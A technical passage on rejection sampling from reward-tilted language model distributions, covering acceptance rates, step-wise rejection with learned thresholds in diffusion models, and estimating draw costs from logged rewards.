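Filtering removes only the last term. For the word "amazing", Kim and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.633 nats between the gold model and the output. If that figure and the acceptance rate of 0.416 describe the same trained model, the gold model is 1.51 nats from the proposal. An exact sampler with this proposal would need at least exp(1.51) ≈ 4.5 draws per sample on average, and possibly far more.

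A proposal can satisfy the constraint every time and still be no closer to the gold model than the base model is. As a comparison, Kim and colleagues let Gemma-2B generate text freely and forced "amazing" in as the last token if it had not yet appeared. The gold model's divergence from this sampler was 6.06 nats, almost the same as its divergence from the base model, 6.07 nats (−log 0.0023). A text in which the word appears naturally before the last token has the same probability under the forced sampler as under the base model, so its density ratio is still 435. An exact sampler would therefore need 435 draws from the forced model, the same number as from the base model.

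Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but the word tended to appear near the beginning of the text, and the samples repeated one another more. A score for shared five-word sequences was 0.032 for the gold model, 0.040 for the trained proposal's output and 0.156 for the prompted output.

To restore the right proportions, the sampler has to use the density ratio again. Kim and colleagues tested this with Quasi Rejection Sampling, starting from a deliberately poor proposal whose filtered output was about 2 nats from the gold model. They estimated the divergence from the word's position in the text, which gives only a lower bound. Halving this bound took 1.36 times as many draws as the plain filter, and reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 times as many. For the same two reductions, a Markov chain method needed 10 and 50 times as many.

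### Rejection at each generation step

Another way to improve the proposal is to apply the acceptance test before the response is finished. Madhow and colleagues do this for diffusion models, including language models that start from a fully masked text and fill it in step by step. Let V(s), the value of an unfinished state s, be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. Their exact sampler draws a next state s′ and keeps it with probability V(s′) · exp(−B/β). The only limit they give on the sampler's compute is the range bound at every step.

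With a fixed B, testing every step saves nothing on average. The average of V(s′) over the draws from s is V(s), so the step takes exp(B/β)/V(s) draws. The target reaches s with a probability equal to the base model's times V(s)/Z. When the draws are averaged over s with these probabilities, V(s) cancels, leaving

exp(B/β)/Z

draws at every step. Whole-response rejection needs the same number of complete responses, each with the same number of steps, so the two methods make equally many model calls.

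Any saving has to come from a threshold that depends on the state. If no next state from s can have a high value, the sampler can safely lower the threshold at s. Madhow and colleagues train a function, called a learnable Chernoff baseline, to predict a threshold for each state. The sampler always keeps a proposal whose value exceeds the threshold, and a setting δ limits how often this happens. This truncation at each step makes the output approximate, and the errors can add up across steps.

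The toy problem has two Gaussian clusters in the plane and a reward for points in a region that the base model reaches about once in a thousand draws. The learned thresholds needed 5.5 times as many model calls as a single unguided draw, while step-by-step rejection with a fixed bound needed 69 times as many. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many calls as the learned thresholds for similar results. Both rejection methods missed the true target because the estimated values were wrong, but adding a best-of-3 pass to the learned thresholds brought their output close to it.

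Another test used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A, B and C, and the reward was one third for each correct letter.

| Method | Model calls, relative to one unguided response | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 1.00 | 0.766 |
| Best-of-2 | 2.00 | 0.893 |
| Fixed bound, β = 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.822 |
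| Fixed bound, β = 0.3 | 1.98 | 0.863 |
| Fixed bound, β = 0.1 | 12.60 | 0.923 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.827 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.885 |
| Learned thresholds, β = 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.917 |

The learned thresholds gave rewards comparable to best-of-2 with 20–40% fewer model calls. All of these runs used δ = 0.5, which allows up to half of the proposals to exceed the threshold. At that setting the theoretical limit on the total variation distance is above 1, which guarantees nothing because the distance never exceeds 1. The evidence that the output resembles the fixed-bound sampler's is therefore the match in rewards.

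For this prompt, whole-response rejection would have been an exact alternative requiring few draws. The possible rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a mean of 0.766 requires at least 30% of unguided responses to score 1. By the ceiling bound, whole-response rejection then needs at most about 3.4 draws at any temperature, compared with 12.6 for step-by-step rejection with a fixed bound. With correct values and B = 1, the two methods would need the same number of draws, so the difference must come from errors in the estimated values or from a loose bound.

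Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, apply an approximate test to short segments of text, with a threshold that rises as the response gets longer. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They report how often a judge preferred the results to ordinary output (for example, 73% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts), but not acceptance rates. They compare their method with best-of-N, using about ten draws to match its computing budget, which suggests that the method generates roughly ten responses' worth of text for each one it returns.

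These studies measured whole-response acceptance rates on GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, using tests for a word, a topic or a sentiment. The rates don't carry over to a much larger model with a learned reward, because the acceptance rate depends on the upper tail of that model's rewards for each prompt.

### Estimating the acceptance rate from logged rewards

A user can estimate the acceptance rate without running the sampler. The data needed are the rewards of n responses drawn from the base model for one prompt, without any selection and with the same sampling settings that the sampler will use. For a valid bound B, the estimate is the average of

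exp((r − B)/β)

over the logged rewards, and its inverse is the estimated number of draws. One log serves for every β and every B.

The terms lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most the acceptance rate a, and the relative standard error with n logged responses is at most 1/√(n · a). About 10,000 logged responses are therefore enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about 10%.

This accuracy holds only if B is valid. Users who don't know the reward ceiling often use the highest logged reward, r̂, instead. The top response then contributes a term of 1, so the estimated acceptance rate is at least 1/n. With 1,000 logged responses, the estimate can therefore never exceed 1,000 expected draws per accepted sample, even if the sampler needs more.

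The estimate is nearly always too high. If the true ceiling is r_max, every logged term is too large by a factor of exp((r_max − r̂)/β). The log also lacks the responses that score above r̂. These add to the true rate, but by no more than their total base probability, which is on average at most 1/(n + 1). When the gap between r̂ and r_max is several times β, that exponential factor is much larger than this correction.

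In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 10, a log of 1,000 failures gives r̂ = 0 and an estimated acceptance rate of 100%. In the Gaussian example with β = 0.5, a log with a typical highest reward gives an estimate of about 90 draws per accepted sample for 1,000 logged responses, 300 for 10,000 and 2,300 for a million. No finite number of draws is enough in that example. An estimate that keeps rising as the log grows is a sign that the log has not reached the ceiling.

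For a program that gives 0 or 1, the user should set B = 1 even if no logged response scored 1. The same 1,000 failures then give an estimate of 22,026 draws, within about 2% of the truth. At 1/β = 20, the estimate is 485 million draws, which would be right if the model never succeeded, but the true number is 998,000. With no solutions in 1,000 draws, the user can say with 95% confidence only that the base model solves the problem less than about 0.3% of the time, so the acceptance rate could be anywhere from two in a billion to 0.3%.

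For a learned reward, a user can also score reference answers, or the outputs of a model tuned on the same reward, and raise r̂ to the highest score found. This works because the ceiling covers every response the base model can produce, including those written by a person or another model. If the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, the user has to check that they allow the response with the highest score. That score is still only a lower limit on the ceiling, but it can be much higher than any score in the log.

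Logs from a tuned proposal can mislead in the same way, because the proposal may rarely produce the responses with the largest density ratios. In the example with the unusual solutions, a million draws from the tuned model would have only a 0.1% chance of containing one. All other responses have a density ratio of at most 1, so a user would estimate from the log that each response takes about one draw instead of 2.16 million. To detect such missing responses, the user has to compute the proposal's probability for responses from another source. Kim and colleagues did this with about 2,300 texts containing "amazing", taken from roughly a million draws from the base model. A kind of text that makes up one in 10,000 of the gold model's outputs would probably not appear among them.

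If a higher reward turns up after sampling has begun, the user can raise B without starting again. The variant of Quasi Rejection Sampling that picks its own constant stores the random number u that decided each draw. In terms of rewards, a response passes when r − β log u exceeds B, so the user can repeat the test on the stored responses with the new B and discard those that fail. Responses that were already rejected would also fail at the higher B.
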